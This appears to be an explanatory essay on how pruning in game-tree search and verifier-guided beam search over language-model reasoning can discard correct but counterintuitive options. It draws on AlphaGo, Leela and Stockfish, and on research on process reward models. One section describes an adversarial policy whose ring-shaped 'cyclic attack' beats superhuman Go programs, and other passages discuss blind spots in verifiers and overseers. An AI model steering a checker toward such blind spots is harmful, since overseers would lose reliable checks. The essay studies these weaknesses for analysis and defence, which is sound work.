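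Looking further ahead sometimes leads to worse decisions in real games too. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in all three games they tested: chess (two endgames), a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

### When forward pruning pays

Smith and Nau used the same two kinds of game, P-games and N-games, to study when forward pruning helps. Every position had three options, and the program kept the two that looked best. For each kind and length of game, they generated 5,000 trees and compared the program's decisions with those of a full search that examined a similar number of positions. Forward pruning generally did better in N-games and slightly worse in P-games.

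In an N-game, a wrong cut usually leaves an option of similar value, and the program uses the time saved to search deeper. In a P-game, the remaining options may differ greatly in value from the one the program dropped. Smith and Nau's earlier study, *Toward an Analysis of Forward Pruning*, found a similar contrast when the program kept only one of two options. As the trees got taller, the values it calculated generally became more accurate in trees like N-games and less accurate in trees like P-games.

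Neither search in the 1994 comparison used alpha-beta, so the savings from forward pruning looked larger than they would in a modern program. At ten levels, the full search generated 88,572 positions and the pruned search generated 3,069. But in the best case, alpha-beta would have evaluated only 485 of the full search's 59,049 leaves, with no risk of changing the result.

Smith and Nau concluded that forward pruning may work well if sibling options usually have similar values and the program can accurately identify the exceptions. They expected the card game bridge to meet both conditions. Players score by winning tricks, one at a time, so the possible results from any point differ by at most the number of tricks left.

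Chess often fails the requirement that options be similar. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sampled chess positions and used Stockfish to judge which side was ahead after each legal move. For each position, they calculated the critical rate, which is the share of alternatives to the best move that change which side is winning. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of positions. In a position with thirty legal moves, a rate that high means at most two of the 29 alternatives keep the same side ahead.

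These figures probably overstate how often a single move decides the game, because the method ignores draws. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as changing the winner, even if the game would be drawn either way. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A program can therefore drop moves almost freely in some positions, while in others one cut loses the game and nearly all the rest are harmless.

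Nguyen and Ramanujan found that in artificial games with a fixed critical rate, alpha-beta searches could get worse with depth, particularly at rates of 0.7 or more. Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many sampled lines, also got worse with more searching in every setting they tested at a critical rate of 1, but almost never at 0.5.

Chess programs still benefit greatly from forward pruning, which suggests that they are good at recognising the exceptional moves they should keep. If only one of thirty moves wins, a program that keeps five at random will discard it five times out of six. A program that uses a short search to choose the five is much more likely to keep it.

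### Are counterintuitive answers the exceptions?

A correct but counterintuitive answer often fails both of Smith and Nau's conditions. The more obvious alternatives are wrong, so keeping one of them doesn't make up for discarding the correct answer. The correct answer is also hard to identify as an exception because it looks wrong on a quick check. So pruning may work well on most questions and still fail on those with counterintuitive answers.

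Whether a search discards a surprising but correct option depends on how it checks its options. A chess program that only counts pieces will reject a queen sacrifice, but one that searches three turns ahead may find that the sacrifice forces checkmate. A surprising answer may also be reachable in several ways, as when a theorem has more than one proof, and then the search can drop one of them and still reach the answer.

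Suppose 10 out of 1,000 questions have counterintuitive answers, and a filter keeps the correct answers to the other 990 but discards the correct answers to those 10. The filter is 99 percent accurate overall, but it has discarded every correct answer that the overseer was unlikely to think of without help.

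## Game programs that search mainly the moves a network favours

Stockfish's rules drop a line at a definite point, so a programmer could list every line they dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, has no such rule. Every legal move stays available throughout the search, but time may run out before the program tries some of them. The untried moves are in effect pruned, because they influence the final choice no more than moves that a rule dropped.

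Programmers turned to this method because older ones failed at Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and nobody could write a formula that judged positions well. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how opinion changed after 2006. Programmers had believed that a search should consider every move, but they learned from this method that in Go and many other games a search could skip most moves and still play well.

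### How long an unlikely move waits

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one line at a time:

1. From the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position outside the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and estimates who will win from there.
3. It adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path, and one to each move's count of visits.

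After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move with the most visits. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give the score that their program AlphaGo used in the first step:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. N(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. P(a) is the policy prior, the probability a neural network gives the move before any search. The second term is a bonus for moves the network favours, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, kept this rule but used a single network for both the priors and the estimates of who will win, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

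UCT, an older form of the method, has no prior and tries every move once before trying any move twice (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*). A search that uses a prior can leave a move untried.

Suppose move A has a prior of 0.3 and move B has a prior of 0.0001, and the program rates all other moves so badly that it hardly visits them. Let c be 1, and let results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. B has no average yet, so the program starts it at 0, the value of an even game.

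If A's average is also 0, then after n visits to A the scores are 0.3√n/(1 + n) for A and 0.0001√n for B. B's score is higher once 1 + n exceeds 0.3/0.0001, so B gets its first visit after about 3,000 visits to A. If A's average is instead 0.1, which means a 55 percent chance of winning, B's bonus also has to make up that difference, and this takes about a million visits to A.

| Prior of B | Visits before B's first, if A's average is 0 | If A's average is 0.1 |
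|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 154 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 10,600 |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 | 1,006,000 |

Dividing B's prior by ten means the search makes ten times as many visits before first trying B when the moves look equally good, but nearly a hundred times as many when the favourite looks slightly better. In a real position, the other moves take up visits too. If all the moves looked equally good, the search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and would first try B after nearly 10,000 visits.

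One visit may not be enough to show B's value. Suppose B is a sacrifice, and the position after it looks bad, with an estimate of −0.2. B now trails A by 0.3 and its bonus has halved, so the search won't visit B again until the total reaches about 36 million visits. The bonus keeps growing with √N, so the search would return to B eventually, but a program playing against a clock may have moved long before then.

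The prior therefore decides when the search first looks at a move, and the early results decide how soon it looks again.

### Two moves with the same odds

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs. The network learned to predict the human player's next move and got it right 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then trained a second network through games against itself, and it beat the first in more than 80 percent of their games. Yet AlphaGo played better when the weaker network's move probabilities guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

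In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Two moves became famous. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 surprised expert commentators and helped it win. AlphaGo was winning game 4 until Lee's move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones, turned the game in his favour.

In a post after the match, Google gave move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", and gave move 78 the same odds. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later page about the program, repeats both figures. The network had learned to predict human moves, so these low odds don't mean that it rated the moves as bad. The search may have used slightly different numbers, because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them as priors.

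Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options in the current position, where every line of the search begins. The large 2015 version of AlphaGo had 1,202 CPUs, and each CPU thread could simulate about 1,000 quick games per second. A search of that size would soon pass 10,000 visits. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so move 37 must have done well enough in the search to overtake moves with far larger priors.

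Before Lee played move 78, AlphaGo's search could consider it as a possible reply only in lines that led to that position. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalls an interview in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the odds of the move below 1 in 10,000. Uberdude argues that few of AlphaGo's simulated games would therefore have included it.

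That explains why the move was a surprise, but not why AlphaGo answered it badly. Once the move had been played, every line AlphaGo searched started from the resulting position, yet *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records a mistake by AlphaGo at move 79. *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (WGBH, 2016) quotes Hassabis's explanation that the value network, which estimates the chance of winning, still gave about 70 percent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

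If the network rated the position that highly after the wedge, an earlier visit to the wedge would probably have returned a similar estimate, and the search would have been unlikely to visit it again. The two moves had about the same prior, so the prior cannot explain why AlphaGo found the move in game 2 but mishandled the wedge in game 4. The search results corrected the prior in game 2, but in game 4 they appear to have confirmed it for several moves too long.

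Another possible reading is that the wedge didn't work. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional player, became convinced of this after reviewing the game. If he is right, AlphaGo was still winning after move 78, and its mistake was to miss the correct reply. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the error the next day.

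A surprising move can look like a blunder without being one. In game 5 AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee capture a group of its stones. Fan, in *Game 5*, a commentary hosted by DeepMind, reports that the program's estimated chance of winning barely changed, unlike in game 4, and AlphaGo went on to win. But a steady estimate doesn't prove that a decision was sound, because in game 4 the estimate was still about 70 percent when AlphaGo made the mistake.

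### Traps that an average hides

Overlooking a move is more dangerous in chess than in Go because one move can end the game. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this danger in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* using traps. A trap is a position where a player's last move lets the opponent force a win. Its level is the number of turns the win takes. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins.

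The researchers took 200 grandmaster games, stopped each after 15, 31, 47 and 63 turns, and checked whether the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or lower. At 47 turns this was possible in roughly 12 percent of the games. In another 200 games, in which a program chose a third of the moves at random, the figure reached 15 percent. These percentages only show how often a blunder was possible, and a player with thirty legal moves may have no reason to choose the losing one.

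They then tested whether UCT, the form of the search without a prior, could recognise the traps with about as much computation as an ordinary minimax search needs to find them. The table gives UCT's estimates for one position at each level. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
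| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap below its best move in all four positions, so it would have avoided the trap each time. But at levels 5 and 7 it rated a forced loss almost as high as its best move, and a small random difference could have reversed the order.

Even with more search time, UCT often missed the deeper traps. The researchers started it in the trap itself, so that it could not neglect the position, and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It soon recognised the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7 its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, though it found the level-7 win in some runs. In the level-7 trap it spent nearly 95 percent of its time examining positions more than seven turns ahead, beyond the point where the opponent could already have won.

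Averaging is part of the reason the search can miss a trap. Suppose the opponent has thirty replies, of which one wins by force and the others leave the game even. The minimax value is −1, a loss, but after one visit to each reply the average is only −1/30. The average falls if the search keeps returning to the winning reply. In a deeper trap, though, that reply doesn't look good until the search has also found the right moves after it. In simplified game trees, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves.

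This differs from the neglect in the worked example. UCT had no prior and tried every reply, but it returned to the important one too rarely. An overseer who samples many arguments about a plan and averages their verdicts could make the same mistake, since one decisive objection among thirty would barely change the average.

Ramanujan and colleagues argue that Go has few traps of this kind because players win by accumulating territory, which seldom happens abruptly. They also gave UCT the evaluation formula from the program GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 repetitions per move, it played only about as well as a minimax search two turns deep. In their view, the nature of chess caused more of the difficulty than poor evaluation did.

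Later programs showed that much better evaluation could make selective search play well. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and combined a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, was still competing at the highest level of computer chess when *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* described it. Leela's remaining weakness is easier to see in positions that people composed to be counterintuitive.

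### Plaskett's puzzle

Several grandmasters failed to solve one such position when James Plaskett showed it to them at a tournament in 1987. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it during a walk in the park. In the corrected version, White can force checkmate in fifteen moves. White begins by giving check with a knight and two moves later, despite already being behind in material, sacrifices more, which makes no sense until one has seen the checkmate.

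*Chess AI* compares Stockfish 14 with Leela Chess Zero on this puzzle. Stockfish found the checkmate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela searched 60 million positions and didn't find it. Leela searches far fewer positions per second because it runs a large network on each one. The researchers calculated that they had given Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, taking the programs' speeds at a major computer tournament as a fair basis for comparison.

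At the first move, Leela's network gave the winning knight check a prior of 7.4 percent and a tempting knight capture 15.8 percent. These priors don't look like a serious obstacle to finding the check. If the two moves had kept looking equally good, the capture would have received about twice as many visits. Because the early results favoured the capture, it received 92.5 percent of the search and the check received 7.4 percent, a ratio of more than twelve to one.

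When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, about a hundredth of the 500 million that Stockfish searched from the same point. In its original search, Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions in lines beginning with that move, so it may not have been far from the answer. But its preferred line departed from the solution two moves later, promoting a pawn instead of giving up the knight.

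Stockfish also overlooked the solution at first. In the original version of the puzzle, which has a small flaw but is still a win for White, the winning sacrifice was not among its top five moves after 77 seconds. The researchers think Stockfish probably placed the sacrifice near the end of its list and searched it less deeply than other moves. It found the solution when it repeated the search at greater depth.

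This is a single puzzle, chosen because it is hard, and both programs have changed since 2021, so it doesn't show that Leela is the weaker player. In most positions, Leela's network directs the search towards good moves, which more than makes up for examining fewer positions.

### Opponents that look for the blind spot

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which wins almost every game, from perfect play, which chooses well in every position. It studies the gap between them in Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough for an exact solver to check each move. An AlphaZero-style program can have a high win rate and still deviate from perfect play. In ordinary games, its opponents may seldom reach the positions where these deviations matter.

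An opponent can also learn to steer the game into positions that such a program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its most successful strategy, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones. KataGo does not detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the attack and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs.

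The attack worked even when KataGo made ten million visits per move. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to try a move with a prior of 0.0001 even when the favourite looks somewhat better. Low priors are therefore unlikely to fully explain why the attack worked. If the network also evaluates the ring as safe, a visit to the dangerous line produces an estimate that shows no danger, as probably happened with Lee's wedge, and most of the extra visits go to other moves.

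Ordinary testing can easily miss such a weakness, as it can miss the locked pawn positions that chess programs misplay. Suppose a program mishandles a ring in one game out of 10,000 against normal opponents. A tester who plays 1,000 games would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the mistake, and fixing it would add almost nothing to the program's rating. But the same mistake could decide most games against an opponent that creates a ring every time.

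KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an existing attacker, after further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo, won 65 percent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from this attack in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move.

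Those two results involve different attackers and different versions of KataGo, so the drop from 65 to 56 percent doesn't show how much the extra search helped. The defensive training did help, since the last attacker won less often than the original one had against a KataGo without it, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each new attacker found a somewhat different version of the ring. The last one used a larger, oblong shape, and the stones inside the ring varied from attack to attack. These variations barely change the correct way to play, and people handle all of them easily.

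## Step-by-step verifiers that discard correct reasoning

A verifier that guides a language model's reasoning can have blind spots, as KataGo's network did. Although no opponent is trying to exploit them, they matter because the verifier determines which unfinished solutions the model continues. If it drops every viable one, more computation on the rest is unlikely to reach the correct answer.

### How a search scores unfinished solutions

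Verifiers that can guide a search include process reward models, which score single steps, and outcome value models, which estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. Developers can train an outcome value model without anyone judging individual steps. They have a model write many solutions, check the final answers, and teach the verifier to predict the outcome from the opening steps. A search uses either kind of score as a forecast of which partial solutions are worth continuing.

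In step-level beam search, the language model writes K possible next steps for each line of reasoning, the verifier scores the extended lines, and the program keeps the b with the highest scores. This repeats until the lines reach final answers. With b = 4 and K = 6, the verifier scores 24 lines at every step and the program deletes 20.

A puzzle about three cards shows how step-by-step verification can go wrong. One card is red on both sides, one is blue on both sides, and one has a red side and a blue side. Someone draws a card at random and puts it down with a red side showing. The chance that the other side is also red is 2/3, because any of three red sides could be showing and two of them belong to the all-red card. Many people answer 1/2.

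Suppose the program keeps one line and considers two next steps at a time. The first candidate, "the card is either the all-red one or the mixed one", scores 0.95. The second, "any of the three red sides is equally likely to be showing", scores 0.80. The program keeps the first, which is true and can still lead to 2/3. The next candidates are "both cards are equally likely, so the chance is 1/2", which scores 0.90, and "the all-red card is twice as likely to show red", which scores 0.70. The program keeps the false step and loses the correct answer. If it had kept two lines, it would have kept the one about the three red sides after the first step and might well have kept it after the second.

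### What early cuts save

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a search uses computation on every line of reasoning it finishes and then discards. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, try to avoid this by discarding lines partway through a step. Their program writes only the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step and scores these fragments with an ordinary process reward model. It keeps the best quarter of the lines, finishes their steps, and branches each into four. They report using 1.4 to 9 times less computation with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, without losing accuracy.

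Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did on SAT mathematics questions. Computation is in units of 10^18 arithmetic operations.

| Cut after | 4 lines: correct | Computation | 16 lines: correct | Computation | 64 lines: correct | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 37.1% | 1.32 | 39.6% | 15.5 | 43.1% | 80.3 |
| 32 tokens | 30.8% | 0.24 | 35.1% | 9.4 | 42.1% | 55.9 |
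| 64 tokens | 32.6% | 0.24 | 38.8% | 4.3 | 42.8% | 49.6 |
| 128 tokens | 34.6% | 0.21 | 39.1% | 3.9 | 40.6% | 45.9 |

With four lines, cutting after 32 tokens lowered the share of questions solved by more than six percentage points. But as with null-move pruning, a fair comparison lets the faster method use the computation it saves. Cutting after 64 tokens with 16 lines solved 38.8 percent of the questions using 4.3 units of computation, while eight lines without early cuts needed 7.5 units to solve the same share. Cutting after 32 tokens with 16 lines did worse, solving only 35.1 percent with 9.4 units.

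A second model, Qwen2.5-3B, often became more accurate with early cuts. With 64 lines and a cut after 64 tokens, its score rose from 51.4 to 53.5 percent, and it used about half the computation. Cheshmi and colleagues think this is because Qwen writes long, exploratory solutions, so dropping the weak ones early makes room for new attempts.

They also prove a limit on the risk. Take the line that will have the highest score when its step is finished. Let Δ be the smallest gap between its expected early score and that of any other line, and let σ measure the noise in the scores. With N lines, the chance of dropping it is at most

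(N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

With 16 lines and a gap six times the noise, the formula gives about 0.2 percent. With a gap equal to the noise, it gives nearly 12, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1.

The theorem protects the line that the verifier will later score highest, which may not be correct. It limits the harm from scoring early but doesn't address the verifier's other mistakes. Cheshmi and colleagues also warn that their method can reject the eventual best line in tasks where early scores predict final quality poorly. This may often be true of counterintuitive solutions, because their openings make sense only after the rest is written.

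Developers can also save computation by consulting the verifier less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity* (2025) describes a search that adjusts how much text the model writes between checks. It was up to 3.1 percent more accurate than beam search and used less than half the computation. The higher accuracy may be partly because fewer checks leave fewer chances to discard correct reasoning.

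### Guided search against independent attempts

The simplest alternative to guided search is repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently and the program discards none until the end. Yu, Li and Wang (2026), in *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two methods on grade-school word problems and competition problems. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and tested both process reward models and outcome value models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

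Guided search did better than repeated sampling with a sample size of one, but repeated sampling did better with 32. Its lead there was larger on hard problems and on problems unlike those the verifier was trained on.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports this reversal for both models, both sets of problems and both kinds of verifier. The advantage of guided search shrank and then disappeared as the sample size grew. One likely reason is that a verifier can rank so many bad lines of reasoning above the viable ones that the program drops every viable one.

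Even rare losses of this kind could reverse the advantage. If a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds about 97 percent of the time. To match that, a guided search has to keep a viable line of reasoning through every cut on 97 percent of problems. For a ten-step solution, this means losing the last viable line at no more than about one cut in 290. Independent attempts fail separately, but the lines in a beam often share their opening steps, so one wrong cut can remove many possible solutions.

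Yu and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the scored lines instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones, and this helped. They measured the improvement when the program selected lines, so their result doesn't show how much better the final answers would be. The improvement does suggest that the verifier's errors follow a pattern. If two of eight lines are viable and the program keeps two at random, it keeps at least one viable line 46 percent of the time. If it keeps the two highest-scoring lines instead, and the verifier consistently ranks the viable ones last, it never keeps either.

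Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 sampled answers is correct, so it overstates how well repeated sampling works in use, where someone still has to pick the correct answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) included that choice in its test, which ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and the process reward model built for it on 23 sets of problems.

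| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Eight full solutions, choosing the one whose last step scored highest | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 lines with 6 next steps each | 71.9% |
| Keeping only the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| Keeping only the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| At least one correct among eight full solutions | 79.8% |

The difference between the first two methods is small enough to be due to chance, but beam search generated considerably more text. The last row shows that on about 7 percent of problems, on average, the model wrote a correct solution that the verifier failed to choose.

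The verifier was also less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its score and whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues tested only this pair of models, but they expect similar results from other verifiers with the same faults.

### Why the highest score can mislead

A verifier's score for a line of reasoning reflects both the line's quality and the verifier's error, so a search that chooses the highest-scoring of many lines favours overrated lines as well as good ones. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan formalise this in a theorem about how often a search will choose a line that can no longer reach the correct answer.

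Suppose the candidates at one step include n viable lines and m non-viable ones, and the program keeps only the one with the highest score. Each score is the line's quality plus independent random noise from a normal distribution. Let γ be the largest quality advantage that any viable line has over any non-viable one, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. (If the verifier has a fixed bias for or against a line, count that as part of its quality.) For any number a, the chance of choosing a non-viable line is at least

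Φ(a)^n · [1 − Φ(a + γ)^m],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first factor is the chance that no viable line gets a noise value above a. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable line gets enough extra noise to overcome its disadvantage. When both happen, a non-viable line has the highest score. Since the formula holds for every a, the most informative choice is the one that makes it largest.

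With two viable lines, six non-viable ones and a quality gap equal to the noise, the best choice of a is about 0.25:

0.599² · (1 − 0.894⁶) = 0.358 · 0.488 = 0.175.

The search therefore fails at this step at least 17.5 percent of the time. If every step offers the same mix, at most 0.825^10 = 14.6 percent of searches still have a viable line after ten steps. The other rows below use the same method, or the version of the theorem for searches that keep more than one line.

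| Viable lines | Non-viable lines | Gap ÷ noise | Lines kept | Failure per step, at least | Surviving ten steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 17.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 35% | 1.3% |

The last row probably most resembles a problem with a counterintuitive solution, because the model rarely proposes the right opening. Of the changes in this table, halving the verifier's noise helps most, but keeping a second line of reasoning also helps a great deal and doesn't require a better verifier.

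The real failure rate can be much higher than these limits. If the viable lines in the first row are all equally good and the non-viable ones all equally bad, the exact failure rate is about 39 percent per step, and fewer than one search in a hundred survives ten steps. The verifier is still better than choosing at random, which would fail 75 percent of the time at each step and survive ten steps about once in a million attempts.

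Guided search would be far better than repeated sampling in this example, so the theorem doesn't show that it is worse. The theorem also doesn't mean that extra candidates always do harm. With four viable and twelve non-viable lines, the lower limit on the chance of failure drops from 17.5 to about 14 percent. Joo and Klabjan are mainly concerned with cases where viable lines are rare, so that most of the extra candidates are bad lines that might score well by luck.

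### Keeping lines that differ

Independent noise is a convenient assumption, but a verifier that overrates one bad argument will probably overrate a rewording of it too. Several versions of the same mistake can then take every place in the beam. Joo and Klabjan address this with a rule they call maximin search, which chooses the set of lines with the largest value of

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities).

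The second sum covers every ordered pair of lines in the set, including each line paired with itself. Identical lines have a similarity of 1, and very different lines have a similarity near 0. A larger B means less trust in the verifier.

Suppose the program can keep two of three lines. Lines X and Y are nearly identical and score 0.90 and 0.88. Line Z takes a different approach and scores 0.80. With B = 0.5, keeping X and Y gives 1.78 − 0.5 · √4 = 0.78. Keeping X and Z gives 1.70 − 0.5 · √2 = 0.99, so the program drops Y and keeps Z. It would keep Z at any score above about 0.59, so an unusual line can be kept despite a moderately low score, but not a very low one.

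Joo and Klabjan compared this rule with ordinary beam search and with choosing among complete solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and number of lines | Complete solutions | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
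| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search did best in all four cases and added less than 1 percent to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved on beam search by an average of 17 to 35 percent, but these are relative gains and depend heavily on AIME, a competition with only 30 problems per set. In one AIME test the score nearly doubled, from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, but this amounts to two or three more problems solved. The results on MATH-500 give a better idea of how much the rule adds.

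They also added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 of the problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 percent. So the rule also helped with independent errors, although they designed it for errors that similar lines share.

Another option is to keep more partial solutions at the beginning. *PRM-BAS* (2025) starts with a wide beam and narrows it by a fixed amount at each step, because its process reward model judged solutions less accurately when they had only just begun. Lim and Lee advise the opposite, pruning more near the root, but Cinquin's correlations suggest that these verifiers are less reliable there.

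### Which error does more harm?

A verifier can pass a bad step or reject a good one. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal and colleagues argue that passing bad steps does more harm, because it leads the search towards wrong answers, whereas rejecting good steps mostly slows it down.

Their theorem concerns a program that samples complete answers and returns one that the verifier accepts. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are correct. If the verifier accepts all 20 and a tenth of the 80 wrong ones, 8 of the 28 answers it accepts are wrong. The program is right 71 percent of the time, and sampling more answers cannot improve that. If the verifier instead rejects half the correct answers and all the wrong ones, the program needs more samples, but with enough of them it is almost certain to be right.

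Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. When a verifier makes both errors, rejecting correct answers lowers the highest accuracy that sampling can reach. If 20 of 100 answers are correct and the verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, it accepts 8 wrong answers. If it also rejects half the correct ones, it accepts only 10 of them, and accuracy falls from 71 percent to 56 percent, however many answers the program samples.

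The theorem also relies on being able to replace a rejected answer with a new, independent one. Beam search can't do this after dropping its last viable line, because everything it writes from then on continues a bad one. If the program keeps a fixed number of lines, overrating a bad line and underrating a good one can have the same effect, because either error can let the bad line take the good one's place. Joo and Klabjan's theorem covers both errors, since the search fails when a bad line gets a lucky score and no good line does.

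The distinction matters more for a filter that drops any line of reasoning containing a rejected step. On the PRMBench test, a Qwen process reward model accepted 95 percent of correct steps but also 69 percent of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before judging a step, accepted only 52 percent of correct steps and 26 percent of incorrect ones. After Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on pairs of good and bad steps, it accepted fewer incorrect steps (47 percent) but also fewer correct ones (87 percent).

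If such a filter's errors were independent, it would have kept 62 percent of correct ten-step solutions before the retraining and 26 percent after. Its chance of catching a single bad step would have risen from 31 to 53 percent. Whether the retraining improved the filter depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The retraining did help in beam search, where only the ranking matters. It raised accuracy by up to 22 percent in guided searches on mathematics and programming problems. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one error can increase the other, and consider keeping both low an open problem.

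### Models that reason at length

Recent reasoning models write much longer solutions, with many more steps at which a verifier could wrongly discard a solution. They can also notice a mistake and start again, so a line of reasoning that contains an error may still reach a correct answer.

*Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that beam search with a process reward model did not consistently beat methods without one on long reasoning of this kind. The expected quality of the steps either peaked and then fell, or fell from the start. Stopping the search when the verifier's scores suggested that quality had peaked worked better. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a related failure. Its search explored more where the verifier was unsure, but extra computation made the results worse on models that had learned to reason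 through reinforcement learning.

Yu, Joo, Cinquin and their colleagues all used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model should write more viable lines at each step, which makes a wrong cut less likely according to Joo and Klabjan's theorem. But its mistakes may be harder to recognise. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade each other's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. When strong models were wrong, they tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak ones often contradicted themselves.

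### Do graders reject unusual solutions?

Zhou and colleagues tested graders on more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The graders wrote out their reasoning and then declared an answer correct or incorrect, without seeing an answer key. They rejected correct answers more often on harder questions, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear relation to difficulty.

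One likely cause is that a grader often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct one. In the card puzzle, a grader that gets 1/2 would reject a sound argument for 2/3 and accept a bad argument for 1/2.

On some hard questions, this made the graders worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always settles on a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, because those match its own. A coin toss would judge both correct and wrong answers accurately half the time.

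Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict also accepted fewer correct answers as questions got harder, although they caught errors on easy questions better than the other graders did.

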